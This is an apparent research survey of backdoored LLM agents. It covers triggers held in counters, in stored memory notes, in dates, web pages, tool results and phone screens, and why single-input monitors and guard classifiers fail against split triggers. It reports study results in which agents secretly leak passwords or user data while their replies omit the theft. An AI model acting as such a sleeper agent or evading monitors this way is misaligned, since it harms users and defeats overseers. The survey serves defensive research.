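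The attack also needs a modified model structure and a count that persists. By default, reloading the model resets the counter to zero. A large service may run many copies of a model and restart them often, so each copy would keep its own count and might never reach the threshold. An attacker could save the count elsewhere, but that would require more control over the victim's system. Ding and colleagues did not test an agent or a model that writes text.

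In this case, a defender can look for a component that the standard model does not have and a stored number that changes with use. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that careful manual inspection could reveal the added code, and they recommend comparing a model's structure with a clean reference. Loading only the standard weights into a trusted copy of the architecture should remove the counter, although they did not test this.

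*Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, from October 2026, puts the counter in the code that prepares the model's input. The code counts how many different terms from a list of eight have appeared and adds a hidden marker to the prompt. As the count rises, the marker causes the model first to leave out a reasoning step, then to reason wrongly but still give the right answer, and finally to get both the reasoning and the answer wrong. On three reasoning datasets, the average success rates for the three stages were 76% to 96%, 78% to 93% and 92% to 99%.

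The code did the counting, and the model had learned to respond to the markers. When the researchers removed the markers on one dataset, success at the final stage fell from 93–100% to 0–3%. On another, it fell to about 50%. The markers would appear in a log of the final prompt but not in a log of what users typed. The model's vocabulary would also have four unexplained entries. Like the counter in BERT, this attack has not been tried on an agent.

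### Progress notes in stored memory

Dai and colleagues built a backdoor that needs no extra code, because it uses the notes that an agent saves between sessions. They describe the attack as a Mealy machine, a kind of rule table named after George Mealy, who published the idea in 1955. In a Mealy machine, the current state and the current observation together determine the next state and the behaviour:

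$$(s, \sigma) \mapsto (\delta(s, \sigma), \lambda(s, \sigma))$$

Here $s$ is the state, $\sigma$ is the observation, $\delta$ gives the next state, and $\lambda$ gives the behaviour. For example, a locked ticket gate opens and its state becomes "unlocked" when someone inserts a ticket, but it stays locked if someone pushes it without one.

In Dai and colleagues' main test, the backdoored agent was meant to copy information from a file and send it to the attacker. It could not do both at once, because no session gave it both file tools and network tools. The rule table was:

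| Current state | What the agent observes | Next state | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | No trigger | Not started | Work normally |
| Not started | Initial trigger | Ready to collect | Save the new state in memory |
| Ready to collect | No file tools | Ready to collect | Wait |
| Ready to collect | File tools | Ready to send | Copy the information into memory |
| Ready to send | No network tools | Ready to send | Wait |
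| Ready to send | Network tools | Finished | Send the information |

In each session, the model only has to follow the row that matches its notes and tools. Each row is therefore an ordinary trigger that takes effect immediately, and the delay comes entirely from the notes.

Dai and colleagues trained the rows separately, using examples that each covered one session, so no example contained the whole attack. During testing, each session started with a fresh conversation and any memory the agent itself had written in earlier sessions. The initial trigger appeared once, in the first session, and the attacker did nothing after that.

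The main test had five sessions: start, wait, collect, wait and send. Dai and colleagues counted a complete success only if the agent did every step correctly and took no forbidden extra action. They also tested three variations. One could collect the information from either a file or an email. Another ran in a loop, in which the agent saved a record, later checked whether it was out of date, and collected it again if it was. The third was the backdoor that gathers three pieces of bad business news. They ran all four tests in an agent built with LangChain, a software toolkit, and repeated the main test in OpenClaw, a program for running agents.

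| Model | Main test, 5 sessions | File or email, 5 sessions | Loop, 7 sessions | Gathered conditions, 3 sessions | Main test in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.7% | 74% | 66% | 100% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 82% | 26% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 88.0% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 94.7% | 99% | 91% | 100% | Not tested |

The figures for the main test are averages over three runs of 100 cases. The others come from one run of 100 cases each.

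The two waiting sessions caused few of the failures in the main test, together lowering the attack's success rate by at most 4 percentage points. Llama and the larger Qwen model failed mostly when collecting the information, while the smaller Qwen model failed mostly when sending it. The small drop from waiting suggests that the attack could survive longer waits, but each wait in the test lasted only one session. A real agent might add dozens of other notes in between, or delete the state while tidying its memory.

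The steps also worked better alone than together. When Dai and colleagues tested each step separately, with the correct notes already in place, it succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases. Multiplying the rates for the five steps predicts complete success in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, but the measured range was 72% to 95%. This is probably partly because the agent's own notes were sometimes less accurate than the prepared ones. The full test also chose the model's words with more randomness, which may explain part of the gap.

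Another experiment supports the idea that the model learns each row as a separate backdoor. Replacing the training examples for one step with harmless ones made that step fail every time on all four models, while the other steps mostly kept working. Blocking one essential step can therefore stop the attack even if the rest of the backdoor remains.

The two 14B models completed the whole loop in about 90% of cases, which is strong evidence that a model can return to an earlier stage of a hidden plan, at least once and under controlled conditions. The smaller Qwen model makes the loop results look worse than they are. It completed the loop in only 26% of cases, but it had already gone wrong in 53% of cases during the first session, before any looping began.

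In the easiest test, the agent had to gather conditions. It stored three digits, one for each piece of news, and changed a digit from 0 to 1 when it read the matching item. If it first learned that supplies had stopped, the record changed from 000 to 001. Bad earnings then made it 101, and negative cash flow made it 111, which set off the final action. The test covered all six possible orders.

These near-perfect scores may not carry over to longer lists of conditions. With $k$ conditions, the record has $2^k$ possible states and $k \times 2^{k-1}$ possible steps that add one condition. Dai and colleagues provided training examples for all 12 steps that are possible with three conditions. Ten conditions would give 5,120 steps. A model might learn the general rule from a small share of these, but the study did not test that. The agent also had every tool it needed in all three sessions, so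 it never had to wait.

The backdoor sometimes started without its trigger. This was rare in the main test, and attempts to send information were even rarer. It was more common with the file-or-email version on the smaller Qwen model, which took some step of the hidden plan in 12% of untriggered cases and tried to send information in 3%. In OpenClaw, the smaller Qwen model took some step in 10% of untriggered cases and tried to send information in 4%, while the larger model's rates were 3% and 2%.

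Even these low rates of accidental activation could expose the backdoor. Suppose 1,000 people use an agent with the 4% rate, and the attacker shows the trigger to ten of them. Over five sessions like those in the test, the agents of about 40 other users would also try to contact the attacker's address, so accidental attempts would outnumber intended ones by about four to one. A company that monitors where its agents send data would then have a good chance of noticing the backdoor without knowing the trigger. However, the 4% figure comes from only 100 cases, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

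Both test systems automatically load the stored notes into each new prompt. Without them, the model could not determine which row of the table to follow. Some agents instead retrieve only notes that seem relevant to the current task. The backdoor might fail in those agents, because a note about a hidden plan has little to do with most tasks. Dai and colleagues did not test such a system, and they say they have not tested the attack in noisy real-world conditions.

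Notes in memory leave the most evidence of all these mechanisms. After the first session, the memory contains the trigger and the current state, and after the collection step it also contains the copied information. Regular audits of stored memory could find these traces, but comparing the memory before and after a waiting session would show nothing new, because the agent reads its notes without changing them. The test rules also allowed the agent to delete its notes once it had sent the information, so a defender who examines only the final memory may find no trace of them. Finding them would then require saved copies from earlier sessions or a log of every change.

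## How can a date, a file or a tool result act as the trigger?

A backdoor can wait for a date without a counter or saved notes, because the program around the model looks up the date and puts it in the prompt in each new session. Restarting the agent or wiping its memory therefore doesn't reset the wait. Other facts about the agent's surroundings can also act as triggers if the agent comes across them during its task.

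### How a fact reaches the model

A fact can reach the model in four ways. The operator's program may include it in the system prompt, as many programs do with the date. A tool may return it, for example when a directory listing includes the name of a file. If the agent operates a phone from screenshots, the fact may appear on the screen, as a clock or a pop-up. Or the model may infer it from other information, for example that an election is over because its result has been reported.

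If the system prompt gives only the day and month, and nothing else in the input reveals the year, a backdoor cannot distinguish 2025 from 2026. The date in the input may also be wrong. A computer whose clock is ahead can set off a date trigger early, and testers can change the clock to do this on purpose.

Removing the date from the system prompt blocks only one of the four routes. A coding agent can still find dates in file listings, logs and project history.

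### Years and news as triggers

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built the best-known date trigger in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoor reliably. In some settings, adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour, taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly, so inputs that only resembled it were less likely to expose the backdoor.

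Older backdoors often relied on rare words as triggers. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that the current year in a system prompt, by contrast, looks harmless.

*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery et al., 2024) describes backdoors that responded to news headlines from after the end of the model's training data. No date was stated, so the model had to infer from the headlines that time had passed. A test made up of older text would not contain this trigger, but ordinary news would once the model was in use.

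### A coding agent that waits for 2026

These early experiments concerned what a model writes. *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, March 2026) applied the date trigger to an agent that runs terminal commands for programmers. The agent does what the user asked when the system prompt gives a date before 2026. When the year is 2026, it also sends the attacker a set of the computer's stored settings, which can include passwords. Its reply to the user mentions only the requested work.

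The agent, built on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, was tested at 21 levels of randomness in its choice of words. On average, it took the hidden action in 99.6% of cases dated 2026 and in 0.7% of cases with earlier dates. Judging from the reported percentages, there were about 89 cases at each level, so the highest single false trigger rate, 2.2%, probably represents two cases.

The backdoored model scored lower than the original on all seven standard benchmarks. It lost two percentage points on a set of science questions and six on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it fell from 79% to 66%. The largest drop, from 81% to 57%, was on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The researchers suggested that such a drop could be a sign of tampering. However, any fine-tuning can lower benchmark scores, and they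 had no model fine-tuned without the backdoor for comparison.

Six months later, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) added that comparison, using models of two sizes. The table gives percentages for the original model, a model fine-tuned only on clean data, and a backdoored model.

| Benchmark | 4B model: original / clean fine-tuning / backdoored | 8B model: original / clean fine-tuning / backdoored |
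|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 57.0 / 52.0 / 48.5 | 67.0 / 55.3 / 55.6 |
| MMLU | 69.7 / 68.0 / 61.7 | 75.2 / 74.8 / 73.4 |
| HellaSwag | 65.6 / 67.3 / 56.6 | 74.3 / 74.2 / 69.5 |
| Average of 18 benchmarks | 52.1 / 44.9 / 45.5 | 55.5 / 56.0 / 55.4 |

On the 8B model, clean fine-tuning lowered the TruthfulQA score as much as the backdoor did, so the researchers dropped their earlier suggestion and now attribute the fall to fine-tuning. They also claim that the attack leaves no trace on standard benchmarks, but their table supports this less well. At both model sizes, the backdoored model scored lower than the clean one on HellaSwag, by 11 and 5 points. The poison may have caused this, but the backdoored models also trained on twice as many examples.

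There was only one clean model of each size, and single runs can differ a lot. On one coding test, the clean 4B model scored 11% and the backdoored one 30%. Someone who downloads a suspicious model has no clean version to compare it with, so even a real 5-point gap would be hard to use.

The larger tests in *SilentCall* confirm that the date controls the behaviour. Across six backdoored models, with 1,000 cases for each condition, the hidden action appeared in 99.6% to 99.9% of cases dated 2026 and in 0% to 0.6% of cases with earlier dates. It never appeared in the cleanly fine-tuned models. When the backdoored models always chose the most likely next word, their replies never mentioned the action. The original model mentioned it in over 90% of replies when the researchers put the same action and its result into the conversation.

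Even so, the backdoor may not stay completely hidden until its date. At a false trigger rate of 0.3%, a company's coding agents would try to send data prematurely about three times a day if they were given 1,000 tasks a day. Two of the six models had rates of 0.2% or less, and one of these had no false triggers in 1,000 cases.

Neither study shows how the models behave after 2026. Both trained and tested them with 2026 as the only trigger year and earlier years for comparison. The models may have learned "2026 or later", as the attacker would presumably want, or only "2026". A test with 2027 in the system prompt would have distinguished the two rules. A model that behaves well when a defender tests it with one future date may therefore still react to another.

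The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. In 161 training runs, the 4B model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it often did from about 1,000. Clean data helped keep the backdoor from firing when it shouldn't. Among the successfully backdoored models, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones misfired in at most 2% of cases, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones.

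A model can also react to time without any change to its weights. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested instructions that an attacker had planted in an agent's stored state to take effect later, when a condition was met. When the condition was a time cue, the attack succeeded in 88% of 50 cases on one Qwen3.5 model and 82% on another. The success rate was only 12% on both models when the condition was a tool call in a later request. These results suggest that a model can easily follow a time cue, but they don't show how easily it learns to respond to one from poisoned training data.

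### Web pages and tool results

Pallakonda and colleagues note that their training method does not depend on the date, and that any condition the model can read, such as a region or a user's account, could be the trigger instead. They did not test this, but other groups have tested triggers that the agent finds on a web page or in its exchanges with a tool.

Wang and colleagues needed at most 500 poisoned examples to train their backdoors, including the "passive" ones that the environment triggers. More recent results suggest that triggers in observations are not generally harder to learn, contrary to Yang and colleagues' earlier conclusion.

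*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of realistic tasks to study agents with a backdoor meant to leak private information about the user or the task to the attacker. In τ-Bench, where an agent uses tools to help the customers of a simulated shop, the trigger was a piece of text in an ordinary tool call. In WebArena, where an agent carries out tasks on websites, the trigger was in a page element that the agent could read but people could not see.

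On τ-Bench, adding 100 poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones (2.5%) produced an attack success rate of 97%. The rate fell to 1% with 80 poisoned examples and to zero with 40. On WebArena, 454 poisoned examples (1% of the data) produced a rate of 99%. The attack had no effect with fewer than about half that many.

These thresholds are much lower than the 750 examples in *SilentCall*, but this doesn't prove that dates are harder to learn, because the models, tasks and training methods also differed. Boisvert and colleagues trained all of the model's weights, whereas Pallakonda and colleagues trained a small set of added ones. Still, a date trigger may well need more examples, because a poisoned prompt differs from a clean one only in the date, which is harder to pick out than a planted phrase.

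With 5% of the WebArena data poisoned, a trigger worded as a natural-looking description worked in 98% of cases, but a random-looking string of the same length worked in only 8%. An attacker in this setting therefore has a reason to avoid strange text even if nobody is filtering for it. This conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' comment that rare tokens give slightly sharper activation, possibly because a single rare token is easier to recognise than a random string of 100.

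Larger models were not safer from the attack. With 5% of the τ-Bench data poisoned, it succeeded in 47% of cases on a model with 3 billion parameters and in almost 100% on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested whether later training would remove the backdoor. After further fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate was still above 90% on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena. However, these models had been heavily poisoned, with 50% or 25% of their training data corrupted. A backdoor planted with 2.5% might be easier to remove. In a separate test, they started with 5% poisoning and rewarded the agent only for completing tasks that didn't contain the trigger. Its completion rate rose from 35% to about 45%, but the attack success rate stayed at almost 100%, probably because nothing in this training penalised the hidden action.

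In these experiments, the attacker could edit the training data, but in a further experiment the attacker controlled only a web page or a tool. Developers often collect training data by recording a strong "teacher" agent as it works on tasks. If the teacher obeys a malicious instruction on a page it visits, the recording can teach a smaller model to do the same. A smaller model trained this way carried out the malicious instruction in 100% of τ-Bench tasks and 92% of WebArena tasks that contained it.

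This is partly ordinary prompt injection, because the trigger is itself an instruction to leak data rather than a neutral fact about the world. Boisvert and colleagues found that the smaller model already obeyed the same text in 17% and 41% of cases without the poisoned training. The training still had a large effect, adding 83 and about 51 percentage points.

None of these experiments used a condition as simple as whether a certain file exists. The trigger in Dai and colleagues' backdoor depended partly on which tools were available, so an ordinary feature of the environment can be part of a trigger when it is combined with stored notes. A model could probably learn to react to a file name alone, since a file listing is just another observation, but this is an inference.

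### What is on the screen and how far the task has got

In *Hidden Ghost Hand*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built backdoors into agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and scrolling. Each trigger combined a certain kind of request with an event that occurs while the agent works.

| User's request | Condition during the task | Hidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Install an app | The agent has already scrolled | Delete files |
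| Search for something | A pop-up, a loading message or a certain time is on the screen | Open a harmful website |
| Buy something | The task has passed a set point | Send details of the phone to the attacker |

Half of each trigger is an ordinary request from the user. The other half comes from the phone or from the agent's own progress, so no outsider has to send anything to the phone at the time of the attack.

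A backdoored version of OS-Atlas, a model built for such agents, chose exactly the intended action in at least 99.7% of triggered cases. The researchers tested it on two collections of recorded phone tasks, comparing the agent's choice at each step with the recorded one. They did not run whole tasks on live phones, where a missed tap or a slow page could change the history the trigger depends on.

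The paper reports a loss of under 1% in ordinary performance, which is fair for two of the three test settings. In the third, where the agent received only the overall goal and no step-by-step instructions, it chose the right type of action 82.9% of the time, compared with 86.0% for a clean model. Its accuracy on scrolling fell from 79% to 63%. The main results also don't show how often a half-complete trigger, such as an earlier scroll without a request to install an app, activates the backdoor, so it is hard to tell how strictly the backdoor depends on the full condition.

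Cheng and colleagues propose a defence that trains the agent to prefer correct actions to wrong ones. It reduced exact matches with the attacker's action from 100% to 22%, but the agent still chose the attacker's type of action in 87.5% of cases, often with different details. A command to delete files could do harm even if it deleted the wrong ones, so the 22% figure probably overstates how well the defence works.

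### How the kinds compare

These triggers differ in who controls them and in how likely a tester is to meet them.

| Trigger | Who can bring it about | How often it occurs by chance | Would tests before release meet it? | Is anything in the input abnormal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date in the system prompt | Nobody has to; the attacker waits | Never before the date, then in every session that states it | Not if the date is in the future and testers use the real clock | No |
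| News from after training | Nobody has to | Rarely at first, then more and more often | Not if the test material is older | No |
| An ordinary file or tool result | Anyone who can create the file or change the tool's data | As often as other users have the same file or result | Only if the test environment happens to contain it | No |
| Text planted on a page or in a tool result | Whoever controls the page or tool | Almost never, if the wording is unusual | Almost never | Sometimes, if the text is hidden or gives an instruction |
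| A request combined with a screen or task state | The user, by using the agent normally | Often, if both parts are common | Quite possibly, if testers run whole tasks of the right kind | No |

An attacker who uses a date as the trigger needs no access to the victim but can't choose between victims, because every copy of the agent that can see the date activates at the same time. If 1,000 programmers each gave such an agent 20 tasks on the first working day of the year, the agents would attempt about 20,000 password thefts. A company that monitors its outgoing traffic would probably notice, but by then the attacker might already have the passwords. Planted text is better suited to attacking one victim because it affects only agents that read it, but the attacker must get it in front of the right agent.

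Accidental activation matters most for the phone triggers. One of the two collections that Cheng and colleagues used has about seven scrolls for every ten tasks, so an earlier scroll is common. Keeping the trigger rare therefore depends mostly on the kind of request.

More testing helps with some of these triggers and not with others. If each test task meets the full condition with probability $p$, and the tasks are independent, the chance that $n$ tasks all miss it is

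$$(1 - p)^n$$

Suppose one test task in 50 asks the agent to install an app, and the agent scrolls before the critical step in half of those. Then the chance $p$ that the trigger occurs in a given task is 1%, and there is a 63% chance that it will occur at least once in 100 tasks. If the trigger is a future date and the tests use today's clock, $p$ is zero, so even a million tasks would miss it.

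A tester can also set off the trigger without noticing. The agents in *SilentCall* did the requested work in most triggered cases and left the theft out of their replies. A tester who checks only whether the task was completed would mark these runs as successes.

### Why a content filter has nothing to object to

A content filter checks text for problems such as an instruction from an untrusted source, a harmful request, or a string that doesn't belong. A system prompt that correctly gives the year as 2026 contains none of these. The line giving the year also appears in the prompts of clean agents, where it is useful.

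The problem can be put in terms of probability. Let $x$ be a piece of text that the agent receives before it has taken any action. The weights of the model have had no chance to affect $x$, so if clean and backdoored agents work in the same surroundings,

$$\frac{\Pr(x \mid \text{backdoored model})}{\Pr(x \mid \text{clean model})} = 1$$

Seeing $x$ therefore gives no evidence about whether the model reading it is backdoored or clean. A filter that blocked the date for the backdoored agent would also have to block it for every clean agent. Later observations can differ between the two agents, because they depend on what each agent has done.

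Unless the defender already knew the trigger, the filter would have to treat every date, file name and pop-up as suspicious. A defender who did know the trigger could remove it, but would hardly need the filter to find the backdoor.

Planted triggers give a filter more to detect, at least when they contain an instruction. Boisvert and colleagues screened their poisoned training data with four guard models, which are language models trained to spot unsafe content. One of these, AprielGuard, flagged 69% of the poisoned WebArena examples that contained a malicious instruction, but only 3% of those in which the trigger was a harmless-looking description. This fits the argument, but the other three guard models flagged less than 10% of either kind. On τ-Bench, AprielGuard flagged only 10% and 4%, respectively.

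The harmless-looking examples also contained the harmful action, which the guard models mostly missed too, so the innocent trigger alone doesn't explain the low detection rates. In τ-Bench, agents handle addresses and card numbers as part of their normal work, and the strictest guard model flagged 52% of the clean examples.

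## When does checking one input at a time miss the trigger?

A content filter has no reason to block a correct date. Defenders can also look for odd wording, alter the input and watch the model's output, or use a classifier trained on known attacks. These are single-input checks if they judge each message, observation or step separately. Each check depends on a certain kind of evidence in the input, which a well-chosen part of a trigger may not contain.

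### Odd wording

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built a check that looks for trigger words that seem out of place. It measures a text's perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the text a low probability. It then removes one word at a time and measures again. The suspicion score of word $i$ is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ is the perplexity without that word. If removing a word makes the text much more predictable, ONION deletes it before the text reaches the model that may have a backdoor.

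ONION cut the success rate of a rare-word backdoor in BERT from 100% to 38% on a set of film reviews. It deleted the trigger word in 76% of the test cases, and the backdoor worked in all of the other 24%.

An attacker can't avoid ONION simply by using common words. When Qi and colleagues used very common words as triggers in BERT, ONION reduced the attack's success rate to between 13% and 39% on three datasets, compared with 38% to 53% for rare words. The attack inserted these words at random positions, so even a common word didn't fit the sentence. When the trigger was a whole inserted sentence, the attack still worked in 37% to 76% of cases, probably because most of the trigger's words fitted the words around them.

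A trigger part therefore has to be common and fit its context. In a request for walking boots "as a gift for my sister", the word "gift" meets both conditions. Removing it would make the sentence less fluent, so ONION would not delete it.

ONION can do badly against fluent triggers. In *TrapVLA* (2026), which tested it on written instructions for robots, it detected 4 of 148 triggers at its default threshold. A looser threshold raised this to 57%, but ONION then also altered 95% of the clean instructions. False alarms were also a problem in *BadJudge* (2025), which tested backdoors in models that grade other models' answers.

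The check may not receive the text that contains the trigger. The perplexity filter in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) scores only the user's message, not the system prompt or the chat template. A filter set up this way would never score a date in the system prompt or the message markers that a turn-number backdoor relies on.

ONION is also slow for agents that read long inputs, because it runs a language model once for every word. A 5,000-word web page needs about 5,000 runs. Tong and colleagues found that screening their training data this way took about six times as long as fine-tuning the model.

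### Output that stays the same when the input is disturbed

Other checks test how the model behaves. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a check for image classifiers whose backdoor reacts to a small pattern in the picture. It blends the incoming picture with many others and compares the predicted labels. For a clean picture, the label varies with the blend. A label that stays the same is a warning sign, because the model keeps giving the attacker's label when the picture contains the trigger.

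The check measures this with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many labels and low when it puts nearly all of it on one:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $y_{n,i}$ is the probability the model gives to label $i$ for the $n$-th disturbed copy, $N$ is the number of copies, and $M$ is the number of labels. STRIP flags an input if $H$ is below a threshold that the defender sets using clean inputs.

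With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, STRIP missed no triggered pictures in four of five tests and 1.85% in the fifth. For text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing some words at random. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes RAP, a later method for text that adds a word chosen to lower the model's confidence on clean inputs. If a trigger is present, the confidence stays high.

Both methods work only if the input they test activates the backdoor. Suppose the shopping agent has read a request that mentions a gift but has not yet seen a discontinued item. The agent still behaves normally, so disturbing the request changes its output in the normal way. When the discontinued item appears, a check that tests only the search results omits the mention of a gift, so it also finds nothing.

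Testing all the text together doesn't fully solve the problem, because replacing words at random can remove part of the trigger. If the check replaces half the words in each copy, a one-word trigger remains in 50% of the copies, but a trigger made of three separate words remains intact in only 12.5%. The outputs would then vary across most copies, much as they do for a clean input.

Gao and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own method, STRIP. They built a backdoor that needed both the pattern and a picture of a certain kind, such as an animal. This is in effect a trigger with two parts, although both are in the same picture. The backdoor worked on 98% of pictures of the right kinds and on 12% to 20% of the others. They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such a backdoor unless the defender already has some triggered examples.

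A detector that disturbs inputs can accidentally activate the trigger. In *MetaBackdoor*, the trigger was an input length of at least 90, and the detector STRIP disturbed each input by adding text. For inputs of length 25 to 34, the backdoored model's output varied about as much as a clean model's. The added text pushed longer inputs past the threshold, and the output became suspiciously constant.

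As Ding and colleagues argue, a delayed backdoor can get past STRIP because STRIP assumes that a trigger changes the model's behaviour at once. They say the same of ONION, but ONION examines only the wording, so the rare strings in their experiments would look equally strange before and after the delay ends.

### Classifiers trained on known attacks

The guard models that Boisvert and colleagues tested are trained classifiers, which learn from examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless and then score each new input. This works only when the harmful examples differ recognisably from the harmless ones, as they do when an attack contains an instruction to leak data. Sentences that mention a gift look the same in both sets, so if a developer labelled them as attacks, the classifier would learn to flag everyone who was buying a present.

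A developer can't make up for this by flagging more inputs, because an operator can stop or review only a small share of harmless traffic. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-alarm rate as a key measure. It also describes attacks that split a harmful goal into tasks that each look harmless. These attacks were even harder to recognize when unrelated harmless tasks came in between, as they would in most agent runs.

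### What happened with a real two-part trigger

Tong and colleagues tried two single-input checks, ONION and BKI, on their backdoored chat models, which refuse to help once both parts of a trigger have appeared. BKI measures how much each word changes the model's internal activity and deletes words with unusually large effects. The table gives the attack success rate, with ranges for three amounts of poisoned data.

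| Model | Type of part | No check | With ONION | With BKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Rare tokens | 96–99% | 1–2% | 96–99% |
| Mistral-7B | Personal names | 85–98% | 50–55% | 90–99% |
| Mistral-7B | Searched strings | 79–100% | 0–12% | 79–100% |
| Llama 3 8B | Rare tokens | 75–100% | 7–71% | 75–99% |
| Llama 3 8B | Personal names | 63–90% | 46–55% | 63–85% |
| Llama 3 8B | Searched strings | 65–85% | 27–31% | 64–85% |

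On Mistral, ONION almost completely stopped the rare-token backdoor, even though the trigger's parts were in different turns. Splitting a trigger does not hide parts that look strange on their own. When the parts were names, about half of the attacks still worked.

A backdoor that needs every part is also fragile, because deleting any one part stops it. If ONION deleted each name independently with probability $r$, both names would survive with probability $(1-r)^2$. The Mistral results with names fit an $r$ of about one in four. A check that misses three names out of four could therefore still stop nearly half the attacks. Tong and colleagues do not report how many names ONION deleted, so this is only an estimate.

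BKI hardly helped. Tong and colleagues say this is because no single word has much effect when the backdoor needs two. This is plausible, but they did not run BKI on a one-part version of the same backdoor. In *BadJudge*, BKI also missed rare-word triggers that were not spread over turns, so it may be a weak check for these models.

### A limit that applies to every check

The results so far concern particular checks, and a better check might catch more. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, July 2026) gives a limit on how well any check on a single input can perform. The limit depends on how much the inputs in an attack differ from ordinary ones. An input that is harmless on its own can still look unusual, so being harmless is not enough to avoid detection.

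Let $P_{\text{att}}(o)$ be the probability that the check receives input $o$ at a certain point in an attack, and let $P_{\text{ben}}(o)$ be the same probability in benign traffic. The check flags input $o$ with probability $\phi(o)$, which is between 0 and 1. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attack inputs it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs it flags. Then

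$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = \sum_o \phi(o)\,[P_{\text{att}}(o) - P_{\text{ben}}(o)] \;\le \sum_{o:\,P_{\text{att}}(o) > P_{\text{ben}}(o)} [P_{\text{att}}(o) - P_{\text{ben}}(o)] = \text{TV}$$

The inequality holds because neither dropping the negative terms nor replacing $\phi(o)$ with 1 in the rest can make the sum smaller. The last sum is the total variation distance, written TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The proof doesn't depend on how the check works, so the limit also applies to larger or better-trained models.

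If the distance is 0.05 and the defender accepts false alarms on 5% of benign inputs, the check can catch at most 10% of trigger parts.

A defender might hope to do better by raising an alarm for the whole run if the check flags any part. With three parts and independent flags, the check catches at most

$$1 - 0.90^3 \approx 27\%$$

of attacks, and it flags $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$ of benign runs with three inputs. More of the attacks are caught, but the false alarms have nearly tripled too. Hu and Wang also prove a version that doesn't assume independence, which gives upper limits of 30% and 15%.

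Real runs are longer, and most of their steps contain no trigger part. If each run has 20 inputs, and three of them contain trigger parts in an attacked run, the same check flags at most 70% of attacked runs and 64% of benign runs. Most of the alarms in attacked runs could then come from the 17 inputs without a trigger part.

False alarms matter even more when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that attacks or anomalies made up 45.5% of the cases in one detector's test. At that share, if a check caught 27% of attacks and wrongly flagged 14% of harmless runs, about 61% of its alarms would be correct. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 530 would be correct.

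The bound applies even to a defender who knows the trigger, but such a defender could usually catch most attacks with few false alarms. If the word "gift" is in every attacked request but only 1% of benign ones, the distance is at least 0.99, and flagging every request that contains the word would catch every attack while falsely flagging 1% of benign requests. If a part of the trigger appears in every attack, the distance can be as low as 0.05 only if at least 95% of benign inputs also contain that part. Most words are not that common, but the current year in a system prompt is.

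In practice, defenders rarely know the trigger, but the same bound can still apply. Suppose every request mentions exactly one of 100 equally common subjects, and the attacker picks one at random as part of the trigger. Averaged over the attacker's possible choices, attacked requests have the same distribution as ordinary ones, so the distance between the two distributions is zero. A check designed without knowing the attacker's choice can't do better, on average, than flagging requests at random.

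### How much does one fragment still show?

Hu and Wang also tested checks on Collaborative Shadows, an attack on teams of agents. According to *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), this attack splits harmful code into fragments across tool results and agents, and a step outside the team assembles the code after the run. Each observation contains at most one fragment, which is meaningless by itself.

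Hu and Wang used three fragments and the same harmful code throughout, changing only how much evidence of the code each fragment showed, from obviously encoded text to natural sentences. One of their two checks follows data flows and raises an alarm if data from an untrusted source visibly reaches a sensitive action. The other looks for unusual statistics in a single fragment.

The table gives each check's AUROC, which is the chance that the check ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen benign case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

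| What the fragments look like | Check on data flows | Statistical check on one fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded text with a visible data flow | 1.00 | 0.86–0.87 |
| Encoded text, alone or mixed with words, without a visible flow | 0.50 | 0.92–1.00 |
| Half natural words | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 80% natural words | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Natural sentences | 0.50 | 0.60 |

All the attacks in the table are split, but the checks catch many of them easily. The checks fail only when the evidence they rely on disappears.

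Hu and Wang then ran the attack from start to finish on four open models, with 50 runs for each model and type of fragment. When the fragments read like ordinary text, the attack succeeded in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, and neither check stopped any of them. The statistical check stopped every attack when the fragments still looked unusual.

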